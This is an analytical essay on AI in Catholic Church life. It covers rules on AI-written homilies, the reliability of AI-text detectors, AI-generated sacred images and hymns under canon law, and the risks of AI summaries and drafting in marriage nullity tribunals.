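The Pillar suggested that a revised Book III could specify that a human being should be the principal author of a homily's text, because preaching is a human act. The phrase "principal author" becomes less clear when applied to an actual homily. Suppose a priest is preparing to preach on the prodigal son, the parable of a father who welcomes home a son who has wasted his inheritance.

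A preacher who asks a chatbot where early Christian writers discuss a parable, then reads the passages in a proper edition and writes the homily himself, is plainly its author. A reader who commented on The Pillar's article praised this kind of research and objected only to letting AI write everything.

The priest might instead ask the chatbot for an outline. It suggests that he begin with the father's patience, move on to the elder brother's resentment and end with families who no longer speak to each other. The priest then writes every sentence himself. The proposal doesn't specify whether the plan or the wording makes someone the principal author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. It defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims and organisation,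 and its prose as the words used to say it. By that definition, this homily has AI ideas and human prose.

If a chatbot writes a full draft and the priest rewrites it, whether the homily is his own depends on what he changes. He could reword every sentence and keep the argument, or keep most of the sentences and replace the argument with something that happened in his parish. The second version is arguably more his own, although it would differ less from the chatbot's draft. Nobody could judge this without seeing that draft, which the priest has probably deleted.

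If a chatbot writes the whole homily and the priest reads it aloud, the homily fails the test. This is true even if he agrees with all of it, because approving a text does not make him its author. The phrase works well only for this case, which is probably the one that worries most people.

The rule could also easily catch the reverse case by mistake. A priest who preaches in his third language might work out his message in his first and have software turn it into good English. Most of the wording would then come from the software, but the faith and the thinking would still be his. Leo's objections apply much less to this than to the borrowed outline.

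A homily written by the parish secretary, or by a stranger on the internet, would also satisfy the wording, because its principal author would be "a human being". If the argument for the rule is that preaching belongs to ordained ministers, the rule should be about the preacher. It should also avoid the word "text", since many priests speak from notes. A better canon might require the preacher himself to decide what the homily teaches and how it applies to his congregation, and let each bishop set rules on drafting, translation and research.

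### Homilies from books

Priests used other people's sermons long before chatbots existed, and publishers still sell collections for every Sunday of the year. In the fifth century, Augustine wrote in *On Christian Doctrine* that men who speak well but cannot compose sermons do nothing wrong by memorising and delivering another man's, as long as they deceive nobody. It is not obvious why a priest who may read out a homily by Augustine may not read out a decent one from a chatbot.

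The usual reply is that ordination ties preaching to the person of the preacher. The Pillar relies on this when it calls liturgical preaching an act closely connected with the charism and power of sacred orders. The Vatican's guidance on preparing homilies supports the reply to some extent, because it calls for prayer as well as a sound text, and a chatbot can produce a prayerful tone but does not pray. The Congregation for Divine Worship's *Homiletic Directory* (2014), whose publication Francis approved, asks the preacher to compose the homily "in a context of prayer", know the people who will be there and reflect on what is happening in their community, according to a summary in The Record's *Vatican gives tips on preparing homilies, tying them to catechism*.

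However, the reply overstates current law. Canon 767 restricts who may give the homily but not who may write it. A priest complies with it even if he reads a chatbot's text aloud, and a lay theologian would violate it by giving a homily she wrote herself. If the directory's standard excludes AI texts, it also seems to exclude most use of printed homily collections, whose authors did not know the congregation either.

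A printed sermon, unlike a chatbot's, was written by someone who believed it, so a priest who borrows it passes on another person's faith and can name that person. A printed sermon also usually sounds generic, which gives the priest a reason to adapt it, whereas a chatbot can include the parish's name, last week's flood and the school's anniversary. This makes it easier to mislead listeners about who did the thinking, and Augustine's permission did not extend to that. A consistent rule would let a preacher borrow from either source, provided he makes the message his own and does not pretend to have written what he did not.

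### How many preachers use AI

The available surveys are mostly of American Protestants, whose sermons are often longer than Catholic homilies and more central to the service. None shows how many Catholic priests use AI.

*New Research*, by the Christian polling firm Barna, reports an online survey of 442 US Protestant pastors in December 2025. In it, 24% said they used AI to help write or edit sermons, 50% used it for brainstorming, and 36% used it for biblical and theological research, while 13% did not use it at all. In early 2024, 12% of pastors had said they were comfortable using AI to write sermons. Barna presents this as a near doubling but notes that the earlier question asked about comfort and the later one about practice.

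Lifeway Research, another Protestant polling organisation, found much less use. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 10% of US Protestant pastors in Lifeway's study called themselves regular users and 32% were experimenting, while 38% were avoiding or ignoring AI. Much of the gap is probably due to the questions, because Barna's results cover specific tasks, including graphic design and email, whereas Lifeway sorted pastors by their general approach to AI. Lifeway's director also said that some pastors may use AI without knowing it.

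A third survey, reported by ChurchTechToday, covered sermon preparation in general. The share of preachers who had used AI for it rose from 43% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, and was still 64% in 2026. A site about church technology may well attract respondents who like technology, so the lack of growth after 2025 is more informative than the 64% figure itself.

For *Preaching with AI*, Mannerfelt and Roitto (2025) interviewed six priests of the Lutheran Church of Sweden and studied their chat logs and sermon manuscripts. The priests mainly wanted ideas and inspiration, and they judged the answers critically against their convictions, training and pastoral experience. Six volunteers cannot represent a clergy, and a priest who lets a chatbot write everything is unlikely to share the logs. But together with Barna's figures, the study suggests that preachers use AI for outlines much more often than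 for whole homilies. This is a problem for the "principal author" rule, which is least clear about outlines.

### How listeners judge AI sermons

American Protestant churchgoers are almost evenly divided over pastors using AI to prepare sermons. In the Lifeway study, 44% saw nothing wrong with it, 43% disagreed and the rest were unsure, Christianity Today reports. People who attended church less often were slightly more accepting. Among pastors, 62% worried that people who use AI do not disclose it.

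Experiments suggest that people object more to the source of a sermon than to its words. In a 2023 experiment, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Researchers told half of them that a human preacher had written it and the other half that an advanced AI program had. Those who believed AI had written it found it less credible (Medical Xpress, 2023). In a related study in an Eastern religious setting, people rated robot preachers a little less credible than human ones (3.12 versus 3.51 out of 5).

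People may also fail to notice that a homily was written with AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Joshua Franklin, a New York rabbi, read his congregation a sermon and asked them to guess who had written it. They couldn't, and some applauded when he told them it was ChatGPT. He replied that he was "deathly afraid". This is only an anecdote from when chatbots were a novelty, and regular listeners may now recognise a chatbot's habits, as The Pillar's correspondents thought they did.

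People react much more harshly to services led by AI. Information Matters' *AI in the House of God* (2025) describes a study of YouTube comments on videos of such services, including one in Germany and one in Texas. Many commenters were strongly opposed, some because they thought a machine has no soul and others because they saw biblical prophecy coming true. People who comment on such videos are not typical churchgoers, and their anger at a service without a preacher is weak evidence of how they would react to a priest they know using AI for part of a homily.

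### Whether a detector could prove it

A bishop who bans AI homilies might run a suspicious one through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The best detectors now rarely mistake ordinary human writing for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%. All three caught nearly all the text AI wrote from a simple prompt. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that general-purpose models now do equally well. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

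Small differences in these rates would matter across a diocese. Suppose 200 priests each write 50 homilies a year without any AI. Of those 10,000 homilies, a detector with Gemini's error rate would wrongly flag about one as AI-written, and one with Originality.ai's rate would flag nearly 400. Free tools can be far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

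Detection is much less reliable for texts that people and AI produce together, and disputes over homilies would usually involve such texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested two detectors on published research abstracts in four fields, including theology. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the 79 theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.1% of those in chemistry. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so these are not proven errors. After a chatbot improved the prose of the same theology abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of them. Both detectors caught fewer than 4% of the study's AI-written texts once these had been run through a "humanizer", software that disguises machine prose. A priest who writes his own homily and has a chatbot polish it could therefore be flagged, while one who generates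 the whole homily and disguises it would probably pass.

Other studies point to the same weakness:

- *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when detectors labelled an essay "AI", but many more when the researchers also counted the label "mixed".
- *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, and they disagreed on 118.
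- In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of AI passages when the model had first seen five samples of the author's real writing. A priest with years of old homilies on his computer has plenty of samples.

Priests who preach in a foreign language have particular reason to worry about being wrongly flagged by AI detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had AI enrich the essays' language, the rate fell to 11.6%. Current commercial detectors make far fewer errors in general, but none of these studies tested them on homilies by immigrant priests.

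Even a perfect AI detector could not settle whether a homily meets a "principal author" rule, because detectors assess wording and the rule also depends on who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge the ideas and the wording separately. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI's in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. When the ideas were human and AI had written or polished the prose, even Fable misclassified the prose as human in about a fifth of cases.

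*Who Wrote This?* distinguishes classifying a text from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions, and a bishop would need the certification. Under canon 50, an authority should gather the necessary information and proofs before issuing a decree against someone, and hear that person if possible. If the case went to a Church trial, the judge would need moral certitude, which excludes reasonable doubt. A score from a company's detection software, for a homily transcribed from a recording, would leave a great deal of doubt.

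### What a bishop could do instead

Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's result as weak evidence and weighing it alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. The explanation is the most useful of these for judging a homily. A bishop or an experienced priest can ask why the preacher chose that verse, what he left out and whom in the parish he had in mind. A preacher who prepared his own homily can usually answer, even if he used a chatbot to find a quotation.

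A norm under canon 772 could require preachers to answer truthfully if their bishop asks how they used AI. The bishop could extend the duty to questions from parishioners, which would suit homilies better than a label read aloud at the start of Mass. A priest could still lie, but lying to his bishop would be more clearly wrong than exceeding a vague limit on how much of a homily AI may write.

A bishop doesn't need to prove AI use to correct bad preaching. Canon 769 already requires preachers to adapt their teaching to the condition of their listeners and the needs of the time. If parishioners complain that every homily is generic, the bishop can raise this with the priest whether the homilies come from a chatbot, a subscription service or a folder of old homilies.

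Priestly formation would probably do more than enforcing rules. Seminaries could have students compare a chatbot's homily with their own and explain what information about the congregation the chatbot could not have had. Neighbouring priests could meet early in the week to discuss the readings, which would relieve some of the pressure that leads them to use a chatbot on Saturday night. A bishop could remind them that canon 767 requires a homily but sets no minimum length. Francis wanted homilies to be brief, and a priest with no time to prepare could give three minutes of his own thoughts.

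If a priest keeps reading out generated texts after all this, the bishop could use canon 764 to restrict his permission to preach. But if he is the parish's only priest, someone else would then have to give the Sunday homily.

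## AI-generated sacred images, hymns and prayers

A picture of a saint can hang in a church for decades, and people may pray in front of it. The Pillar wrote in August that many Catholics had noticed more AI-generated sacred images in teaching material and in worship aids, the leaflets parishes print with the readings and songs for Mass. It also listed AI-generated hymn texts among the issues many Catholics find most pressing, but described no particular hymn. Most of the cases that have caused public arguments involve pictures.

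### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The most contested picture is in a Catholic church in Novolukoml, north-eastern Belarus. It shows Carlo Acutis holding a rosary and an open laptop. Acutis was an Italian teenager who built a website about Eucharistic miracles, died of leukaemia in 2006 and became a saint in 2025. A prompt engineer, a photographer and a designer made the image with AI, and the parish put it on a side altar over an older icon of Mary Magdalene, according to The Christian Post's *Catholic archbishop stirs debate for blessing AI-generated icon* (2026). Tadeusz Kondrusiewicz, a retired archbishop, blessed the new image during Mass on 11 October 2026, hoping it would encourage people to use technology well.

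Believers objected on social media that an AI-generated image cannot be an icon. Meduza's *Catholic archbishop in Belarus blesses AI-generated icon of Carlo Acutis* (2026) found no earlier blessing of such an image in any other country. The parish priest, Nikolai Lipsky, thanked the makers for a "new, unique icon" and praised Acutis for using computers to draw people to the Eucharist, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (Лаврентьева, 2026, *Святой в джинсах и с ноутбуком*, "A saint in jeans with a laptop"). Acutis's use of computers is a good reason to honour him, but it does not answer the objection to how the picture was made. The blessing doesn't show that the local bishop approved the image, because the archbishop who gave it is retired and no longer governs a diocese.

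After similar complaints, a Catholic retailer called the Little Catholic Box announced in June 2026 that it would commission human artists for its popular saint trading cards, whose pictures it had made with AI. It cited customers' opposition and *Magnifica Humanitas*. The owner, Greg Johnson, told The Blaze for *A Catholic company was using AI* (2026) that AI had seemed the fastest and cheapest way to produce the cards, and that the company would never win back some of the customers it had offended. The company kept selling the first set, although it admitted it was uneasy about doing so.

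Other churches have displayed generated images with less publicity. A parish in Durham, North Carolina, showed an AI-generated Nativity scene at Christmas, the subject of a conference paper, *Putting the “Gen” in Genuflect* (2026). In 2025 St Andrew's church in Salzburg hosted an exhibition of hundreds of short AI videos of furry animals by the artist Philipp Timischl. Kayser-Bril (2025) argued in *AI Jesus* that the exhibition did not quite fit the Vatican's guidance on AI. A rule about sacred images might not cover it, because people were unlikely to pray to the animals.

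Parish publicity is probably a much more common use of AI. Deacon Matthew Glover, chancellor of the Diocese of Little Rock, Arkansas, said that flyers for festivals and other gatherings were among the most common uses of AI he saw in schools and parishes. *Experts see promise in AI as tool for parish flyers, promotions* (Maraist, 2026) also quotes Mim Scholle, a parish volunteer in Virginia, who noticed that a woman in a picture advertising a parish women's group had a pile of hands in her lap. Scholle does not blame people who make such flyers, because she knows how little time they have.

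### Who controls images and texts now

Canon 1188 keeps the practice of displaying sacred images in churches for veneration. The images should be moderate in number and suitably ordered, so that they do not confuse people or encourage inappropriate devotion. The canon does not regulate how images are made. In practice, a parish priest can usually put up a new picture without asking, although the bishop can order him to take it down. Canon 392 lists the veneration of saints among the matters in which bishops must prevent abuses.

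Church law on sacred images used to be stricter. In 1563 the Council of Trent required a bishop's approval before anyone placed an unusual image in a church. The 1917 Code of Canon Law kept that rule and also required Church censors to examine sacred pictures before printing. The 1983 Code has neither requirement. Under the older rules, the Little Catholic Box would have needed permission for its cards, and an image of a saint in jeans with a laptop would probably have counted as unusual, whether a person or an AI made it.

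The Church controls the words of the liturgy much more closely. Under canon 838 the Holy See publishes the liturgical books, and bishops' conferences prepare translations for Rome to confirm. Canon 846 forbids a priest to add to the prescribed texts or change them on his own authority, so he may not replace the opening prayer of Mass with a chatbot's version. But parishes write some prayers themselves, including the intercessions, the short petitions that the congregation answers together. These can change every week, and universal law does not require anyone to approve them in advance, so a parish secretary could easily have a chatbot write them.

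Hymns also formally need approval. The general instructions for Mass let a parish replace the prescribed chants with other suitable songs that the bishops' conference or the diocesan bishop has approved. In the United States, the bishop of the diocese where a hymn is published approves its text. A music director who generates a hymn with AI and prints it in the parish leaflet a few days later bypasses this procedure, as would one who wrote the words himself.

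Canon 826 requires permission from the bishop or his vicar to publish prayer books, and canon 827 requires similar approval for catechisms and other writings used to teach the faith. Under canon 830, the censor must consider only whether a text agrees with Church teaching on faith and morals. A book of chatbot-generated prayers to St Joseph could therefore pass if it contained no doctrinal error, and the censor would have no reason to ask who wrote it.

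These controls mostly do not cover bulletins and flyers. Canon 827 also forbids parishes to display, sell or give away writings on religion or morals in church without permission. A strict reader could apply this to a leaflet with a generated prayer, but less easily to a poster for the parish picnic or a picture without text. Canon 823 gives bishops a general duty to watch over the effect of the media on faith and morals, which includes websites and social media accounts. It allows a bishop to intervene but does not require anyone to send him posts before publishing them. Some dioceses permit these uses, including the Diocese of Orange, California, which allows AI for bulletins, children's videos, teaching material and liturgical planning, according to The Pillar.

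### Whether a sacred image needs a human maker

Many Catholic artists think it matters that a person makes sacred art. Kathleen Carr, president of the Catholic Art Institute, told the National Catholic Register for its article *‘Art’ificial Intelligence* that AI images are not really art because no human imagination or hand created them. She argued that artists mirror God by bringing beauty and order into the world. Raúl Berzosa, a painter who has designed stamps for the Vatican, concedes that some AI images are very beautiful, but Spirit FM quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't live what it depicts". He regards sacred art as the product of reflection and believes that an artist's time and effort give a work its personal imprint.

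This resembles Leo's argument that AI cannot share the faith in a homily, but it is harder to turn into a test for pictures. The Church has never required painters to be ordained, and has accepted work from people who did not share its faith. Le Corbusier, who was not a practising Catholic, designed the pilgrimage chapel at Ronchamp in France. If the test is human intention rather than faith, the Novolukoml picture may pass, since three people decided to show this saint with these objects. Berzosa's point about time and effort is more persuasive. A painter has to decide how a saint's eyes should look, whereas someone who types a prompt may leave that decision to the software.

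Some Catholics use AI to generate sacred images because they dislike the existing ones. Father Timothy Sandquist complained in The Catholic Spirit's *Saints come to life through artificial intelligence* that he always saw the same four or five paintings of Thomas Aquinas, and that much other saint art looked like porcelain dolls from the 1920s. His collaborator Ahlquist, a teacher, uses AI to depict saints in styles such as Art Nouveau and fantasy video games. Ahlquist said the project made the saints more real to him and deepened his faith. ChurchPOP's *Let's use AI for the glory of God* supported him by citing Jesus's saying that every good tree bears good fruit.

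His experience is better evidence about making such images than about looking at them. He spent considerable time with each saint's image, comparing versions and often correcting them in Photoshop, whereas a parishioner may only glance at a generated image in the bulletin.

An older argument supports judging an image by its content and use. The Second Council of Nicaea, which defended sacred images in 787, taught that the honour given to an image passes to the person it represents. On this view, someone who kneels in Novolukoml prays to Acutis and not to the software. Catholics have prayed for generations before cheap colour prints and plaster statues cast from moulds. The usual objection to this comparison is that a factory copies a work somebody made, but a believer who doesn't know a picture's origin can pray before it in the same way.

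Judging images by their content would still exclude many generated ones. An image that gives St Peter another apostle's symbols teaches the viewer something false, whether it was generated or painted. AI makes such errors more likely when the person requesting the image knows too little to spot them.

Two further objections are weaker grounds for a Church-wide rule. Crisis Magazine's *Is AI sacred art actually sacrilegious* argues that using AI to produce sacred art is sacrilege, although it introduces the idea as a gut feeling. The Catechism defines sacrilege as treating sacraments, or persons, things and places consecrated to God, unworthily, and generating a new picture does not seem to do that. National Catholic Reporter's *AI-generated religious imagery prioritizes novelty over God's commandments* argues that AI images steal from artists by taking their work without attribution, and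 that they remove the incentive to hire artists. Using software trained only on licensed or very old works would address the first complaint but not the second, which is the one Leo's own plans for the arts come closest to addressing.

### Leo's October address to artists

On 2 October 2026, Leo told artists and curators at a meeting organised by the Dicastery for Culture and Education that the Church needs them, especially now that it is so important to tell human art apart from machine output. In this address, *To the Artists participating in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) argued that there is an "ontological difference" between art and an image that a program calculates from millions of existing pictures, meaning that they are different kinds of thing, however alike they look. He said that algorithms lack the human spark that authentic art preserves, a phrase he took from no. 122 of his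 encyclical.

He also contrasted search engines, which return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want, with art, which keeps raising questions. He feared "homogenization". U.S. Catholic's *AI has no place in the parish bulletin* similarly complains that AI-generated graphics all start to look the same.

In the address, Leo did not mention parish images, forbid any use of AI or tell bishops to do anything. His argument does not lead directly to a ban either, because a parish can use a picture without calling it art. It supports labelling more directly, because if people should distinguish human art from machine output, they need to know which is which. Critics of the Novolukoml blessing still cited his teaching against it, and The Christian Post quoted the shorter version of the argument he had posted on X.

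Leo's practical response has been to support artists, and he spoke of renewing the Church's alliance with them. The Vatican also runs a contemporary art space near St Peter's, which showed work by the British painter George Rouy in May, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* reports that the Vatican has since announced an international exhibition of contemporary art, held every three years, to celebrate human creativity. These projects may produce good art, but they will not supply the images parishes need for their weekly leaflets.

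### The comparison with Marko Rupnik

The Pillar compared the argument over AI images to the dispute over Marko Rupnik, a Slovenian priest whose mosaics decorate churches and shrines worldwide. Several women accuse him of abuse, and a Vatican trial was still pending in August 2026. Bishop Jean-Marc Micas of Lourdes said Leo told him he had personally ordered Rupnik's images removed from Vatican News. In August 2026 Micas also announced that the Lourdes shrine would permanently cover its remaining Rupnik mosaics before Leo's visit in September, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo personally ordered Vatican to stop using Rupnik images*.

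The Pillar concluded that Catholics care how people create sacred art, and that the conflict over AI images will probably continue unless Church authorities give guidance. The first point is sound, because many people can no longer pray in front of the mosaics, even though they look the same as they did before the accusations. Someone who learns that a favourite picture came from a chatbot may also see it differently, though surely with much less pain.

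The comparison fails because the harms differ. Alleged victims have said that some of the abuse happened while Rupnik was working on images and was closely connected with his ideas about art. Displaying the mosaics can hurt particular people, and covering them protects those people. An AI-generated Nativity scene has no accused maker or victims of that kind. The Rupnik case also gives little support to the idea that having a human maker makes an image fit for worship, since a human made the mosaics.

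Officials can list Rupnik's works and remove them one by one. This would be harder with AI-generated images, because parishes can make new ones every week and people may not recognise them as generated. The dispute does offer a useful precedent, since Leo changed what the Vatican's website published by giving his own staff an order, without a new canon. He could stop Vatican News from using generated sacred images in the same way.

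### A ban, prior approval or labels

A ban on generated images, hymns and prayers in worship would be easy to explain and would not affect flyers. It would fit the view that sacred art requires a human maker. But its definition would have to address artists who use AI for a sketch and then paint the picture themselves. For texts, a ban would raise the same problems of proof as a ban on AI homilies. It would also not cover most of the images people complain about, because they appear in bulletins and on Facebook. If Leo applied a ban to existing pictures, the parish in Novolukoml would have to remove an image that an archbishop had blessed.

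Prior approval would let a bishop judge the picture itself. Loyola University New Orleans, a Jesuit university, already applies such a rule to its publicity. Its *Artifically-Generated Imagery and Assets (AI Art)* requires the marketing office to approve any AI-generated image before public use, partly because such images often contain errors. A diocese could not easily do this for everything its parishes publish. If each of 100 parishes used one generated picture a week, the bishop's office would receive 5,200 requests a year. The office could manage if the rule covered only pictures for lasting display in churches and hymns that parishes intend to sing repeatedly. Leo could revive the old rule on unusual images for this purpose and apply it to human artists as well, so that no one would have to decide what counts as AI.

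The archbishop of Aracaju requires human review, which is a lighter version of prior approval. He also bans false depictions of real people, and the rules, as Narjara reports them, forbid using AI to reconstruct a real person's face in place of a photograph. There are many photographs of Acutis but none of St Peter, so a parish in Aracaju might be allowed to use an AI-generated image of Peter but not one of Acutis, unless the archbishop meant the ban to protect only the living.

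Labels suit publicity and websites best, because readers can ignore a picture they dislike. The magazine U.S. Catholic does not publish art made solely with AI except for a specific editorial purpose, such as illustrating an essay about AI, and it always discloses such art. Labels help less in church, because parishioners cannot easily avoid a picture over a side altar, and a notice that it was made with AI might distract them from the saint.

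The most workable rule would probably require prior approval for lasting images and new hymns, and labels for other generated pictures. Intercessions need neither approval nor labels if the priest reads them before Mass and corrects any errors. A diocese could also reduce demand for generated pictures by paying artists to illustrate the main feasts and letting parishes use their work for free. The Little Catholic Box found that commissioned art took longer and cost more, but a diocese would pay for each picture only once, and its parishes could print it every year.

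## AI in marriage tribunals

The Pillar considers the tribunal the most likely place for a diocese to use large language models in its daily work, because tribunal staff write so much. Most of that writing is about whether a particular marriage was valid.

The Church does not accept that a civil divorce ends a valid marriage. A divorced Catholic who wants to marry again in church can ask a tribunal for a *declaration of nullity*, often called an annulment, which states that the marriage was never valid. The tribunal decides whether something essential was missing on the wedding day, for example because one spouse acted under threat or secretly rejected part of what marriage involves. Under canon 1060, the tribunal must presume that the marriage is valid until someone proves otherwise.

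The Church counted about 56,000 ordinary nullity cases worldwide in 2002. More than 46,000 ended in favour of nullity, about two thirds of them in North America. American caseloads have fallen considerably since then, but canon 1453 still requires tribunals to take care that a case lasts no more than a year at first instance and six months on appeal.

Marriage tribunal case files are long. One that the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome uses as a practical example has 123 pages. A judge who sat on 200 cases of that length in a year would have to read 24,600 pages, or about 100 every working day. A tribunal might therefore want software that summarises the files.

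### One case from petition to sentence

Suppose Maria divorced Daniel and claims that he had decided before their wedding never to have children. Under canon 1101, a marriage is invalid if a spouse deliberately excluded one of its essential elements. A firm decision never to have children can count as such an exclusion, but a plan to wait a few years usually does not. The tribunal therefore has to find out whether Daniel had ruled out children or only wanted to delay having them.

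Maria begins with a petition. Canon 1504 requires it to state what she wants and, at least in general terms, the facts and evidence behind it. A chatbot could help her arrange the events of her six-year marriage in order. It could also give her legal phrases she doesn't understand or suggest the wrong ground for nullity, which could lead everyone in the case to look for the wrong evidence. The judicial vicar, the priest who heads the tribunal, admits the petition if it has some basis. After giving Daniel and the defender of the bond a chance to comment, he sets the exact question the judges must answer (canon 1676).

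The judge, or an *auditor* appointed to collect evidence, then questions Maria and Daniel. Since a reform in 2015, canon 1678 has allowed their statements to count as full proof if nothing else in the case weakens them. AI could suggest questions, but canon 1564 forbids any that hint at the answer. For example, it could suggest "What did the two of you say about children before the wedding?" but not "Did Daniel tell you he would never want children?"

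The witnesses are Maria's sister Laura and Daniel's friend Luis, who speaks only Spanish. Under canon 1471, the judge must appoint an interpreter who takes an oath, and the record must contain Luis's words in Spanish with a translation added. Software can draft the translation, but a human interpreter has to answer for it because software cannot take an oath. Luis testifies that Daniel did not want children *yet*. If the transcript or translation omits "yet", evidence for the marriage becomes evidence against it. Canon 1567 requires the notary to record the exact words on the central points, and canon 1569 lets the witness correct the record before signing it. A tribunal could safely use automatic transcription if it kept both safeguards.

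Laura also brings a screenshot of a message in which Daniel appears to have written "no kids, ever". Under canon 1544, a document has force as evidence only if it is an original or an authentic copy that the judge and the other side can examine. *Marriage and canonical process in the digital era* (Palumbo, 2022) discussed digital evidence in nullity cases before chatbots became common. AI has made forgery easier, so the judge should ask to see the phone and question Daniel about the message.

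Once the evidence is complete, canon 1598 requires the judge, under penalty of nullity, to let the parties and their advocates inspect the *acts*, the written record of the case. AI could prepare an index or a timeline to help them, but giving a party a generated summary in place of the record would breach the canon.

The *defender of the bond* then submits observations, which under canon 1432 must include every reasonable argument that the marriage is valid. In Maria's case the defender would stress Luis's "yet" and ask whether the couple ever discussed names or schools. A chatbot could search the file for such details, but a busy defender might also sign a generated list of standard objections. If Daniel takes no part in the case, the defender may be the only one arguing for the marriage, and a careless one would leave Maria's account almost untested.

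Three judges normally decide a marriage case, although a single cleric may do so where a diocese cannot form a panel. Under canon 1609, each judge writes a conclusion with reasons before they meet to discuss it. If all three asked the same program to analyse the file, they could arrive with much the same opinion, and the discussion would lose most of its value.

One judge then writes the sentence, which must give reasons in law and in fact, and submits it to the others for approval. AI could correct the language or check names and dates against the file. If it drafts the reasons, it may state conclusions that the judges never discussed or cite decisions that do not exist.

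An error at this stage is harder to catch than it used to be. Before December 2015, a second court had to confirm a ruling of nullity. The reform abolished this requirement, as *A Decade of Mitis Iudex. Lights and Shadows* (2026) recounts. Unless Maria, Daniel or the defender appeals in time, the first ruling takes effect, and Maria may usually marry again.

### Moral certitude

Canon 1608 requires a judge to have moral certitude before ruling for Maria. In a 1942 address to the Roman Rota, the Vatican's main appeal court, Pius XII placed this certitude between absolute certainty and mere probability. The judge must have no reasonable doubt, even if the opposite remains possible in theory. Under the procedural rules Francis issued with the 2015 reform, it is not enough for most of the evidence to point one way. A judge who thinks it 80% likely that Daniel meant "never", but has a specific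 reason to believe Luis, must therefore rule that Maria has not proved her case.

The canon also requires the judge to derive certitude from the acts and the proofs, and to weigh the proofs according to conscience. Popes have described this as a spiritual task as well as a legal one. Francis told the Rota in 2024 that prayer is essential to judging and that a judge who cannot pray should find another job (Holy See, 2024). He also called reaching moral certitude a great responsibility because of its effect on people's lives (Aleteia, 2024). In January 2026 Leo warned the same court against a cold application of the law and a compassion detached from truth (*Pope Leo XIV warns Roman Rota against ‘dangerous relativisation of truth’*, Catholic Herald, 2026).

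An AI-generated summary could weaken this process even if every sentence in it were true. If it shortens Luis's testimony to "Daniel was reluctant to have children", it omits the word "yet", and a judge who reads only the summary cannot weigh that word.

A draft can also influence a judge who does read the file. *Inteligencia artificial y potestas regiminis* (Ramos-Zaga, 2026) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation uncritically. The research found this bias in trained professionals as well as beginners, and in people who had enough information to question the recommendation.

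In *Intelligenza artificiale e processo di nullità matrimoniale*, Mioli (2026), who favours using AI, gave two AI systems the anonymised file of a real case from Bologna. The husband claimed that he had married intending to divorce if things went badly. One system, NotebookLM, concluded that the marriage was null. When Mioli asked it to argue the opposite, it produced six points and concluded that the evidence did *not* reach moral certitude. The system did as it was asked, but a judge who sees only one such text could easily mistake fluent argument for a conviction based on the evidence.

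Judges in marriage tribunals already depend on other people's work. An auditor may question witnesses whom the judges never meet, and the judges then read the transcript. Unlike an AI program's analysis, the transcript contains the witness's own words and signature. The judges can also ask the auditor whether a witness hesitated, whereas a program that was not used at the interview can only analyse the same transcript.

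### Written questionnaires

The Pillar reports that parties and witnesses in some dioceses complete long written questionnaires. Maria might receive dozens of questions about both families, the courtship, the wedding and the breakdown of the marriage, and answer them at home. Laura would get a shorter set. Written questionnaires save staff time and suit witnesses who live far away. Some people also find it easier to write about a painful marriage than to describe it to a stranger.

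The Code's rules on testimony are written for questioning parties and witnesses in person. Witnesses normally testify at the tribunal (canon 1558). The judge, a delegate or an auditor questions them with a notary present (canon 1561). Nobody may give witnesses the questions beforehand (canon 1565), and they must answer orally without reading from a text, except for figures and accounts (canon 1566). Canon 1534 extends most of these rules to the parties as far as possible. In the Holy Cross file, the petitioner gave her statement to the instructing judge at the tribunal's seat in Cosenza.

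Tribunals that use questionnaires can cite two exceptions. If someone refuses to appear, canon 1528 lets the judge obtain a declaration before a notary public or "in any other legitimate manner". If a witness must recall events from long ago, canon 1565 lets the judge disclose some of the subjects in advance. Neither exception makes a posted questionnaire the normal way to collect testimony. But canon 1527 admits any useful and lawful proof, so a judge may still give written answers some weight, and no canon automatically voids a sentence because of them.

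A friend or an advocate could always have dictated a witness's written answers, but a chatbot is available to every witness at no cost, and it tends to remove what a judge needs to see. Under canon 1572, the judge considers whether a witness is consistent or wavering, and whether the testimony comes from personal knowledge or from hearsay. Suppose Laura types: "He used to say kids would ruin his life, or maybe that was after the wedding, I'm not sure." A chatbot asked to improve this might return: "Before the wedding, Daniel consistently expressed firm opposition to having children." Laura might sign it without meaning to deceive anyone, but it omits her doubt about the date. That doubt was the most important part of her answer, because only what Daniel intended at the wedding counts.

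The tribunal could not reliably detect this afterwards, because AI-text detectors do poorly on text that mixes human and AI writing. Banning chatbots outright would be hard on witnesses who write badly or in a second language. Live questioning would help more, because an auditor who asks Laura when Daniel said this, and how she knows, will probably hear the doubt again.

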